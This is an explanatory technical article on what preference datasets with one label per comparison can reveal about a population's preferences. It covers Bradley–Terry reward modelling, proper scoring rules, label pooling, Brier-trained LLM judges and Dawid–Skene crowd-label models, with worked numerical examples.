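# Recovering population preference distributions from a single annotation per comparison

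## What a single annotation records

A preference dataset records people's choices between pairs of language model responses. Developers use these datasets to make models behave more as people want, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns to predict the choices, and its output is used as a score. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. People frequently disagree about which of two responses is better, but a typical dataset holds only one person's choice for each pair and does not show what anyone else would have chosen. How much such data can still reveal about a population's preferences depends on which feature of those preferences one wants to know.

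### How a preference dataset is made

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected an early and influential dataset. A crowdworker typed a message to a chat model, read two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and then continued the conversation. The crowdworker could also mark how strong the preference was. Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. Developers often simplify graded answers in this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one, and notes that developers have reduced such answers to a binary signal for training.

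A single annotation records a comparison and a label. The comparison, written x, is a prompt with two candidate responses, A and B. The label is one annotator's choice between them, recorded as 1 for B and 0 for A.

To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and each ranking supplied a set of pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that most comparisons received a label from only one contractor, "for cost reasons", and concede that collecting several labels for each could have shown where the contractors disagreed. One label per comparison has since become the convention. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, but keep only one, chosen at random, to reproduce the usual conditions.

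Even when developers pay for more labels per comparison, processing may remove the disagreement among them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which three to five people judged each comparison. NVIDIA kept the three judgements that agreed most, averaged and rounded them, and discarded comparisons on which even those three differed widely.

If an entry includes an annotator identifier, a researcher can tell which labels on different comparisons came from the same person. These are called linked labels, and labels without an identifier are anonymous. A comparison that already has a label can also be labeled again, either by a different person (a second-annotator label) or by the same person (a repeat label). The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*,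 has linked labels and, for part of the data, second-annotator labels. Repeat labels are much scarcer. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used datasets seldom have the same person judge the same output twice.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn labels into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. A reward function r gives each response a number, and the probability of choosing B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

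P(B chosen over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ equals 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows in B's favour. If r(A) = 0.6 and r(B) = 2.0, the gap is 1.4 and the probability of choosing B is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80. Rewards of 10.6 and 12.0 would give the same probability. Comparisons can therefore determine only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

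Developers usually build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. For each label, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). When B's score exceeds A's by 1.4, a label for B incurs a loss of 0.22 and widens the gap a little, while a label for A incurs a loss of 1.62 and narrows the gap about four times as strongly. If four labels in five favour B, these effects balance and the gap stays the same. The model can therefore learn a probability from binary labels, provided there are enough of them.

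If a model only has to fit one label, a choice of B, the loss keeps falling as the gap in B's favor grows, and the best-fitting probability of choosing B is 1. In practice, the gap stays smaller because the same parameters also have to fit the labels on every other comparison, and because training commonly makes only one pass through the data.

Real choices can violate the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the probability that one response beats another in the data, without assuming how the choices were generated. It proves that Bradley–Terry training finds the set of probabilities closest to the true ones among those that a single reward function can produce, but these can still be inaccurate. For example, if a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B,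 C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single reward function can reproduce this cycle. Given equally many labels on each pair, the best fit assigns all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

### Three targets

One can apply the Bradley–Terry formula to a population or to a single person, and the results differ when people disagree. Let p_h(x) be annotator h's own probability of choosing B on comparison x. A value of 0 or 1 means the annotator would make the same choice every time, and a value in between means the choice would vary. In the formal model of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each comparison goes to a randomly drawn annotator, who has a personal reward function r_h and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, so p_h(x) = σ(r_h(B) − r_h(A)). *Pairwise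 Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference, which restricts p_h(x) to 0 or 1.

The vote share p(x) is the average of p_h(x) over the target population:

p(x) = E_h[p_h(x)]

It is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population chooses B.

Persistent disagreement v(x) is the variance of p_h(x) across annotators:

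v(x) = E_h[(p_h(x) − p(x))²]

It is zero when everyone has the same probability of choosing B, however uncertain each person may be. It reaches its maximum, p(x)(1 − p(x)), when nobody wavers at all. That maximum is also the variance of a single label from a random annotator, and the label's variance splits exactly into two parts:

p(x)(1 − p(x)) = v(x) + E_h[p_h(x)(1 − p_h(x))]

The last term measures how much individuals waver in their own choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) defines persistent disagreement in the same way but codes the two choices as +1 and −1, so its value is four times v(x).

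Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Response A is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time. Response B speaks of the love and support of the user's faith. Suppose the vote share is 0.5. In one possible population, every annotator is torn and equally likely to choose either response, so p_h(x) = 0.5 for each of them and v(x) = 0. In another, half the annotators always choose the religious response and half never do, so v(x) = 0.25. A single reward function fitted to either population gives the two responses equal rewards, which accurately describes every annotator's view in the first population but no one's in the second.

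p(x) and v(x) each describe a single comparison. The taste distribution describes how whole reward functions, rankings or types of annotator are spread across the population, so it also determines how people's choices on different comparisons are related. Suppose we add a second comparison, between a short reply and a long one, and the population again splits into two firm camps of equal size. If everyone who wants the religious reply also wants the long one, there are two types of people. If the two tastes are unrelated, there are four types, each a quarter of the population. The taste distribution differs between these cases, but both comparisons have a vote share of 0.5 and persistent disagreement of 0.25 in each.

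### Identification and estimation

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its value. Estimation is the problem of approximating that value from a finite dataset. A lack of identifiability and estimation error can look alike in a small dataset, but collecting more of the same data reduces only estimation error.

The vote share is identifiable from anonymous labels, because the fraction of people who choose B converges on p(x) as more people label comparison x once each. With few labels, however, the estimate is imprecise. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, observe that the average of m annotators' labels is an unbiased estimate of the vote share, with a variance that shrinks as 1/m. For independent annotators, the variance is p(x)(1 − p(x))/m. In the example, the standard error is 0.05 with a hundred labels, 0.16 with ten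 and 0.5 with one, and the estimate from one label can only be 0 or 1. A useful estimate from one label per comparison therefore requires pooling, which means using labels on other comparisons, or by other annotators, to estimate a quantity that has too few direct labels.

The average agreement rate between annotators does not determine how preferences are distributed within each comparison. Two randomly drawn people agree on x with probability 1 − 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time in its training data, and Ouyang and colleagues report about 73% for InstructGPT. A rate of 73% would arise if every comparison split the population 84 to 16, or if 54% of comparisons split it evenly and the rest were unanimous.

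Single annotations can't identify persistent disagreement, for a different reason. If a million people each labeled the example once, anonymously, the labels would be half A and half B whether everyone chose at random or half the people always preferred A and the rest always preferred B. Adding labels from second annotators wouldn't distinguish these two populations, but repeat labels from the same people would.

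| Labels on the example | Everyone tosses a coin | Two firm camps |
|---|---|---|
| One label from each person | Half choose B | Half choose B |
| Second-annotator labels | Two people agree half the time | Two people agree half the time |
| Repeat labels | A person makes the same choice again half the time | A person always makes the same choice again |

The last row holds only if the annotator judges the comparison afresh the second time. An annotator who chose at random the first time and repeats that choice from memory will appear to have a stable preference.

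Linked labels provide the corresponding information about the taste distribution. If the population consists of two types, everyone who chooses the religious reply also chooses the long one, whereas if it consists of four, only half of them do. Anonymous labels on the two comparisons would look identical in both cases, and Halpern and colleagues say the true distribution is impossible to recover without annotator identities.

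All of this assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the target population, which they seldom are. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues say their model reflects that group's preferences. In Anthropic's procedure, the crowdworker who chose between two replies had usually written the message that prompted them. People who wouldn't ask that question might choose differently. More labels from the same source would make the estimate more precise but not closer to the vote share in a wider population.

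### Why each target matters

A calibrated judge needs the vote share. Developers increasingly use language models in place of people to compare responses, and Li and colleagues argue that such a judge should output the probability that a person would prefer B. The judge is calibrated if, for example, people choose B in 80% of the comparisons to which it assigns 0.8. Suppose the true vote share is 0.8 and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and a randomly drawn person's choice. A forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.16, while a flat verdict for B (a forecast of 1) has one of 0.20. If the vote share is 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 and a flat verdict has one of 0.50. The source of the disagreement doesn't matter for this purpose, so 0.5 is the right forecast for both the coin-tossers and the two camps.

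Personalisation helps only when people's disagreements persist. In the example, an assistant that gives everyone the same reply matches a person's choice half the time in either population. An assistant that learns each user's camp can match every choice in the divided population, but it has nothing to learn about the coin-tossers. Saravanan and colleagues describe the decision as whether to average disagreement away as noise or preserve it through personalisation.

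The decision matters in practice because some judgements are very unstable. In PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A system personalised to those scores would be fitting noise. A high v(x) also needs careful interpretation, because it may not reflect a conflict of values. One annotator may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such cases call for a clearer question.

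A developer needs a taste distribution to aggregate a population's conflicting preferences into one policy or a small set of policies. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy for each of several reward functions. The system could then show users a range of replies, let them pick the policy that suits them, or draw a policy at random according to its weight. Each reward function has to combine tastes that can plausibly occur in one person for its policy to express a coherent outlook. Separate vote shares do not show which tastes commonly occur together.

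Averaging preferences into a single reward is also difficult because a vote share doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose seven people in ten mildly prefer A, with a reward gap (B minus A) of −1, and the other three strongly prefer B, with a gap of +5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's vote share is about 0.49, yet the average gap is +0.8 in B's favour. A population in which everyone has a gap of −0.055 would produce the same vote share, but its average gap would favour A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) therefore describes the population-average preference as unidentifiable from choices alone when annotators are anonymous and their tastes differ. Even if it could be identified, the average may not be the right target, since it treats one person's unit of reward as equal to another's.

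## Pooling labels across similar comparisons

Estimating a vote share directly takes many labels on the same comparison. *PieAPP* (2018) describes a dataset of human judgements about distorted images. The researchers needed 40 responses per pair of images to estimate each share to within 0.15 of the true one with a probability of at least 0.94. Doing this for all 77,280 training pairs would have taken about 3.1 million responses, so they collected responses for only some pairs and estimated the shares for the rest with a statistical model.

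Datasets with one label per comparison rely on the model even more heavily. A single label is an unbiased estimate of the vote share p(x), but if p(x) = 0.7, it is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons with a vote share of 0.7, each labeled once by a different person. About 700 of the labels will be B, and the fraction of B labels will have a standard error of about 0.014. That fraction is a good estimate of the vote share on each comparison, even though each has only one label.

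Real comparisons differ from one another, and nobody knows in advance which ones have the same vote share. A trained predictor partially pools their labels. Because its parameters are shared across comparisons, each label changes the forecast for its own comparison and for similar ones. With enough labels, the forecast approaches the average label among comparisons with the same features. If those features capture everything that affects the vote share, this average is p(x).

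### Why binary labels can teach a probability

Whether a model learns p(x) depends on how training penalises errors. A proper scoring rule gives a probability forecast its best expected score when the forecast equals the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Two strictly proper rules, the Brier score and the log loss, are common in machine learning, and lower values are better for both. If y is the label and q is the forecast probability of B, the Brier score is (y − q)². The log loss is −log q when the label is B and −log(1 − q) when it is A.

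Write p for p(x). The label is B with probability p, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the variance of the label, which no forecast can change. The other term is zero only when q = p. For the log loss, the expected value is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p. With a vote share of 0.7, the expected losses are as follows.

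| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Raising the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 improves the Brier score on a B label from 0.09 to 0.01, but worsens it on an A label from 0.49 to 0.81. B labels are more common, but not by enough to make up for the larger penalty on A labels.

Many plausible penalties lack this property. The expected absolute error |y − q| is 0.7 − 0.4q when p = 0.7, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained to minimise it would learn to predict the majority's choice with certainty, so its forecasts would not reflect the other 30%.

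The expected Brier score, averaged over a dataset, equals the average of (q(x) − p(x))² plus a constant, so the best predictor matches the vote share on every comparison, even though each has only one label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which uses the Brier score to decide which comparisons to label next, notes that such expected losses depend only on the probability of each label, so the labels don't have to be independent. But if a few annotators supply most of the labels, the dataset contains less information about the population than its size suggests.

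Ordinary reward-model training already uses a proper scoring rule, because the Bradley–Terry loss is the log loss with q = σ(r(B) − r(A)). But developers may have little reason to check the resulting probabilities. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to rank responses correctly. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking but changes a forecast of 0.70 to 0.84. A reward model can therefore rank responses very well and still estimate vote shares poorly.

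### What pooling assumes

The argument so far concerns expected losses, but on a finite dataset, a sufficiently flexible model could memorise every label, reach zero training loss and forecast only 0s and 1s. To recover vote shares from single labels, a developer has to make assumptions about the annotators, the model and the vote shares.

Pooling, like direct estimation, needs annotators who are a random sample of the target population. Suppose 70% of people prefer B on some kind of comparison, but those people are twice as likely as the others to label it. The fraction of B labels will then approach 1.4/1.7, or 82%, and training with a proper scoring rule will lead the model to predict 82% instead of 70%.

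The model must also be flexible enough to represent the true vote shares, and its training data must cover the differences between responses that matter where developers will use it. Pukdee and colleagues call their measure of this coverage connectivity. It compares how much two reward functions differ on the training comparisons and on the test comparisons, taking the worst case over all the reward functions the model could learn. When connectivity is low, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training data and still disagree widely on the test data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. Connectivity was lower for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and for PKU-SafeRLHF, another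 safety-focused dataset, and the models trained on them were right 74% and 75% of the time. The test labels came from another reward model, and accuracy is a looser standard than a correct vote share, but the result illustrates how labels on one kind of comparison may be of limited use for another.

Finally, vote shares must vary smoothly with the features available to the model, so that similar comparisons have similar vote shares. Sun and colleagues explain why reward models depend on this by comparing them with chatbot rankings. In one public ranking, 130 chatbots took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each, which is plenty to estimate a separate score for every chatbot. A typical preference dataset has N responses but only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears once. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.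 A reward model can work with fewer because it computes scores from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text, so a label on one response also affects the scores of responses with similar embeddings.

Under this smoothness assumption, Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as labels accumulate, provided that a reward function exists and training comes close enough to the best fit. Their result also suggests that vote shares are easier to learn than rewards, because a small error in a probability p corresponds to an error in the reward gap about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. That factor is 4 for an evenly split comparison and about 21 when the vote share is 0.95.

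*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a finite-dataset bound on regret, the loss from acting on the estimated reward. The bound is tighter when most vote shares are far from 0.5, meaning that annotators largely agree. Someone interested in disagreement will care most about the comparisons where annotators are more evenly split.

Pooled estimates can converge extremely slowly. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) gives the standard convergence rate for averaging the labels of a comparison's nearest neighbours. If the vote share depends on d features and can't change faster than some fixed rate, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of labels. Halving the error takes 16 times as many labels with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten. Embeddings commonly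 have thousands of dimensions, so pooling can work well only if vote shares depend on much simpler patterns within them.

Barber's main result concerns confidence intervals for the probability of a label when no exact case ever recurs. Without any assumption of smoothness, intervals that must be valid whatever the true probabilities are do not shrink to zero width as the dataset grows. If the vote share for B were 0.7 on every comparison, a 90% interval would have to be at least 0.83 wide on average, even with unlimited labels. This is because 70% of the labels would also be B if everyone chose B on a random 70% of comparisons and the other option on the rest. No test could distinguish these two situations with one label per comparison, and the same ambiguity arises among any comparisons that a model treats alike.

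*Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) studies M equally likely cases. With n labels, assumption-free intervals can shrink if M is well below n², because some cases will then recur by chance and show how much their labels vary. For 50,000 labels, n² is 2.5 billion. But a dataset that deliberately labels every comparison only once has no repeats, so second-annotator labels are needed to check a predictor's vote shares without assuming smoothness.

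The estimates may still be accurate, but single labels can't prove it. Held-out labels can show whether the forecasts are calibrated, but calibration alone is a weak test. If the order of the two responses is random, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Held-out Brier scores or log losses are more informative because they also measure how well a model distinguishes between comparisons, but the unknown variance of the labels makes it hard to say how close even the best model is to p(x).

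### When no reward function fits

Single labels contain information about vote shares whether or not people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues call the probability that one response beats another in the data the conditional preference distribution. If the dataset contains y beating y′ with probability P(y, y′), and the reverse with probability P(y′, y), it is

P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y))

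With randomly assigned annotators, this is the vote share, and a sufficiently flexible predictor that looks at both responses together could learn it directly.

A Bradley–Terry model can match the vote shares exactly only if their log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons (*Attention Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). For example, if 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, each preference has log-odds of 0.85. The preference for A over C must then have log-odds of 1.69, so 84% of people must prefer A to C.

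The three-way cycle described earlier breaks this rule, but a population with a clear overall ranking can break it too. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 20% rank them C, B, A, 10% rank them B, C, A and 10% rank them C, A, B. Then 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives quite different percentages.

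| Pair | True vote share | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The fit ranks the three responses correctly, but it misses every vote share by about 0.10 and predicts the largest margin for the closest pair. More labels would not fix these errors. Bradley–Terry training also weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so the mix of pairs changes the fit. If the data contained almost no comparisons between A and C, the fit would be nearly exact on the other two pairs but would predict 0.84 for A over C, when the true share is 0.60.

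Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences among 16 items. The Bradley–Terry model was true in one version, and in the other they added cycles to the preferences without changing the best-fitting rewards. With 128 labels, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.069 when the model was true and 0.102 when it was false. With 131,072 labels, the errors were 0.028 and 0.066. The estimated rewards approached the same target in both versions, so most of the error that remained in the second came from the model itself. Because they chose the size of the cycles, the experiment doesn't show how large this error is with human preferences.

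A Bradley–Terry model can always represent the preferences if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources. The model may not fit datasets in which someone wrote the winning response by editing the losing one, because the two responses are then closely linked.

Even when the model fits well, the estimated vote share may not reflect people's considered views. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models annotators who fall back on defaults, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats, when they aren't paying full attention. Bradley–Terry rewards can represent a consistent default of this kind perfectly. The estimated vote share then correctly predicts what people choose, but they might choose differently on reflection.

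### Training a judge on single labels

Li and colleagues avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption by training a language model to state the vote share itself. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, may write out some reasoning, and gives a number q between 0 and 1 as the probability that B is better. A program extracts the number and compares it with the single label y. The reward is

1 − (q − y)²

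or 0 if the program can't find a valid number. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so that higher is better. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on the log loss, replacing any forecast below 0.001 or above 0.999 with the nearer limit so that one confident mistake couldn't incur an unlimited penalty.

The judge is trained by reinforcement learning. For each comparison it produces 32 answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When the label is B, higher forecasts score better, with 0.9 scoring 0.99 and 0.7 scoring 0.91. When the label is A, 0.9 scores 0.19 and 0.7 scores 0.51. Over many similar comparisons where B's vote share is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.75.

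Li and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this reward reports p(x) on almost every comparison. The judge may give different forecasts on different runs, so let m and V be the mean and variance of its forecasts on one comparison, and let s be the probability that it gives a valid number. Its expected reward is

s × [1 − (m − p)² − V − p(1 − p)]

This is highest when the judge always gives a valid number (s = 1), always gives the same number (V = 0), and that number is p. If p is 0.7, a judge that answered 1 on 70% of its runs and 0 on the rest would have the right average but would score only 0.58, while one that answered 0.7 every time would score 0.79. The log reward gives the same result, except for vote shares outside its limits. The proof assumes that the judge can express the right number for every comparison, and it concerns the best judge under the true distribution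 of labels. It therefore depends on the same assumptions as any other form of pooling and doesn't determine how many labels are enough.

Giving up the Bradley–Terry formula can also make forecasts inconsistent when the two responses are swapped. If the vote share for the response labeled B is 0.7, the forecast for B should be 0.3 after the swap. Bradley–Terry models guarantee this, but a judge that reads the responses in order may not. Li and colleagues included both orders in the training data, but the two forecasts from their Brier-trained judges still summed to a value that differed from 1 by about 0.10 on average.

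### Fifty thousand comparisons or ten votes each

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to use 50,000 labels. They trained one set of judges with reinforcement learning on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, and another with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. The fine-tuned judges learned to write out the fraction of votes for B. The test used 1,000 other comparisons with ten votes each. The table gives the mean squared error between the forecast and observed vote shares for two base models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

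| Method | Comparisons × labels | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, judge states a probability | none | 0.1255 | 0.1823 |
| Supervised | 5,000 × 10 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 5,000 × 10 | 0.1033 | 0.1033 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0934 | 0.1192 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 50,000 × 1 | 0.0764 | 0.0893 |

On both models, training on single labels with the Brier reward gave an error about a fifth lower than ordinary supervised training. The log reward was less successful, and on Qwen it did worse than either supervised method. Li and colleagues suggest that its heavy penalties for confident errors made training unstable.

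One explanation for the advantage of single labels is that they cover a greater variety of comparisons, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a group of similar comparisons has an average vote share of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across comparisons, and a developer wants to estimate the average with 100 labels. One label on each of 100 comparisons gives a standard error of 0.046, while ten labels on each of ten comparisons give 0.075. The labels are equally noisy in both cases, but the second estimate depends more on which comparisons the developer happened to choose, because there are only ten of them. If new comparisons cost nothing, spreading the labels out is never worse for estimating the average.

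The winning judge is still far from precise. Its mean squared error of 0.0764 corresponds to a typical error of 0.28 in the vote share. Part of this error comes from the test, since ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true share, but that accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error. The judge's typical error against the true share is therefore at least 0.23. In one example from Li and colleagues, the Brier-trained Qwen judge gave a probability of 0.99 to a response that had received seven of ten votes.

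Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, also came close. It adjusts a single number to make all of an untrained judge's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" more or less confident. Its error was 0.0839 on Gemma, lower than with supervised training on ten labels per comparison, and 0.1173 on Qwen. Much of the improvement on Gemma may therefore have come from correcting overconfidence, which doesn't require the judge to learn anything new about which comparisons divide people.

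The two sides of the budget test differed in their training method as well as their labels. Supervised training treats the vote share as text to reproduce, so it doesn't inherently penalize large errors more than small ones, whereas the Brier reward does. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by training Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. This version still agreed with the majority less often and was less well calibrated than the one trained on 50,000 single labels. That supports their explanation, although they ran this check on only one of the two models.

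A more serious limitation is that every label came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, rather than from people. The model was told to judge as one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concision. The persona for each vote was chosen at random, with an "everyday user" four times as likely as any other. This guarantees the random assignment that pooling requires, which human datasets rarely achieve. One model following seven short instructions may also produce votes that are much easier to predict than a human population's. Li and colleagues ran only one test on individual comparisons with human labels, and it measured agreement with the majority of three annotators, not the accuracy of the vote share.

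## Learning from crowds: annotators who err around one answer

Pooling labels across similar comparisons ignores who supplied each label. An older line of research uses that information, assuming that every item has one correct answer and that people disagree because some of them get it wrong. A researcher who knows which labels came from the same person can then estimate how often each person errs and rely more on those who err least.

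*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the idea for patient records, where answers about the same patient may conflict and the true one is unavailable. The model is still in use, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several language models that may each have their own biases.

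### The Dawid–Skene model

The model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each correct answer. With two possible answers, two numbers determine the matrix. The sensitivity α_j is the probability that annotator j chooses B when B is correct, and the specificity β_j is the probability that j chooses A when A is correct. The parameter π is the fraction of items for which B is correct. The model assumes that each annotator's error rates are the same on every item and that annotators err independently.

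If we knew the correct answers, we could count each annotator's errors. If we knew the error rates, we could work out the probable answers. Expectation–maximisation (EM) alternates between the two. The expectation step, or E-step, uses Bayes' rule to find the probability μ_i that B is correct on item i:

μ_i = π a_i / (π a_i + (1 − π) b_i)

Here a_i is the probability of the observed labels if B is correct, and b_i is their probability if A is correct. If annotators 1 and 2 choose B and annotator 3 chooses A, then a_i = α₁α₂(1 − α₃) and b_i = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)β₃.

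The maximisation step, or M-step, re-estimates the error rates and counts each item as partly B and partly A:

α_j = (sum of μ_i over the items j labeled B) / (sum of μ_i over all the items j labeled)

The formula for β_j is the same, with 1 − μ_i in place of μ_i and A in place of B. π is the average of μ_i. The procedure can start from the fraction of annotators who chose B, as in this example.

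| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Initial μ | μ after one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | B | B | A | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | B | A | B | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | A | A | A | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 5 | A | A | B | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 6 | A | B | A | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The initial values of μ add up to 3. Annotator 1 chose B on the first three comparisons, whose values add up to 2.33, so the M-step gives α₁ = 2.33/3 = 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.67 for each of the other two annotators. Each specificity equals the corresponding sensitivity because the table is symmetric, and π is 0.5.

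In the E-step, the labels on comparison 2 have a probability of 0.78 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.173 if B is correct and 0.22 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.049 if A is correct. The probability that B is correct is therefore 0.173/0.222, or 0.78, up from 0.67 because annotator 1, who agrees with the others most often, now has more weight. Further iterations raise annotator 1's estimated accuracy to 1, at which point the "correct" answers are simply annotator 1's labels. Six comparisons are too few to justify such confidence, but in large datasets too, an annotator who agrees with the consensus gets more weight, which moves the consensus closer to that annotator.

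EM never lowers the likelihood of the labels, but it may settle on a solution that is only locally best. Even with unlimited data, swapping the correct answer on every item and changing every annotator's accuracy from p to 1 − p would leave the probabilities of the labels unchanged. Researchers therefore have to assume that annotators are usually right. With that assumption, the model is identifiable if at least three informative annotators label enough of the same items (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*).

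The Dawid–Skene model works well when correct answers exist. In one dataset, 164 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 800 pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues report that majority voting gave the wrong answer on 10.3% of the pairs and the model on 7.3%. In another dataset, Bluebird, the error fell from 21.3% to 12.0%.

### Adding a classifier

The Dawid–Skene model takes no account of what an item contains. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, replaced π with a separate prediction for each item, p_i = σ(w·x_i), where x_i is a list of the item's features and w is a list of weights. The E-step becomes

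μ_i = p_i a_i / (p_i a_i + (1 − p_i) b_i)

The M-step updates the error rates as before and also retrains the classifier, with μ_i as its target. The classifier acts like one more annotator who has labeled every item. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.3, and the only human label is a B from someone who is right 80% of the time. Together, they give B a probability of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63.

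Raykar and colleagues tested the method on 75 breast lesions, each assessed by four radiologists. They measured the probability that a classifier would rank a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. It was 0.83 after training on the majority vote, 0.88 with the joint method and 0.91 after training on biopsy results. The biopsies gave them a standard that didn't depend on the radiologists' opinions, but preference datasets have no such standard.

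### One label per item

The original Dawid–Skene procedure breaks down when each item has one label. That label is also the majority vote, so it becomes the first estimate of the correct answer. Every annotator then agrees with the "correct" answer every time, and the M-step rates them all as perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, used a classifier's prediction as the missing second opinion. Their algorithm, model-bootstrapped EM, works as follows:

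1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Treat its predicted answer for each training item as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label for each predicted answer. These fractions form the annotator's confusion matrix.
3. Use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each possible answer, given the annotator's label and confusion matrix.
4. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

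Steps 2 to 4 can be repeated, but two rounds of training were enough in the experiments.

Suppose some annotators are always right, others choose at random between two labels, and the first classifier is right on 90% of items. The accurate annotators will agree with the classifier about 90% of the time and the random ones about 50%. With 100 labels from each person, the standard errors are 3 and 5 percentage points, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. This only works if each label is linked to its annotator and the classifier hasn't memorised its training data.

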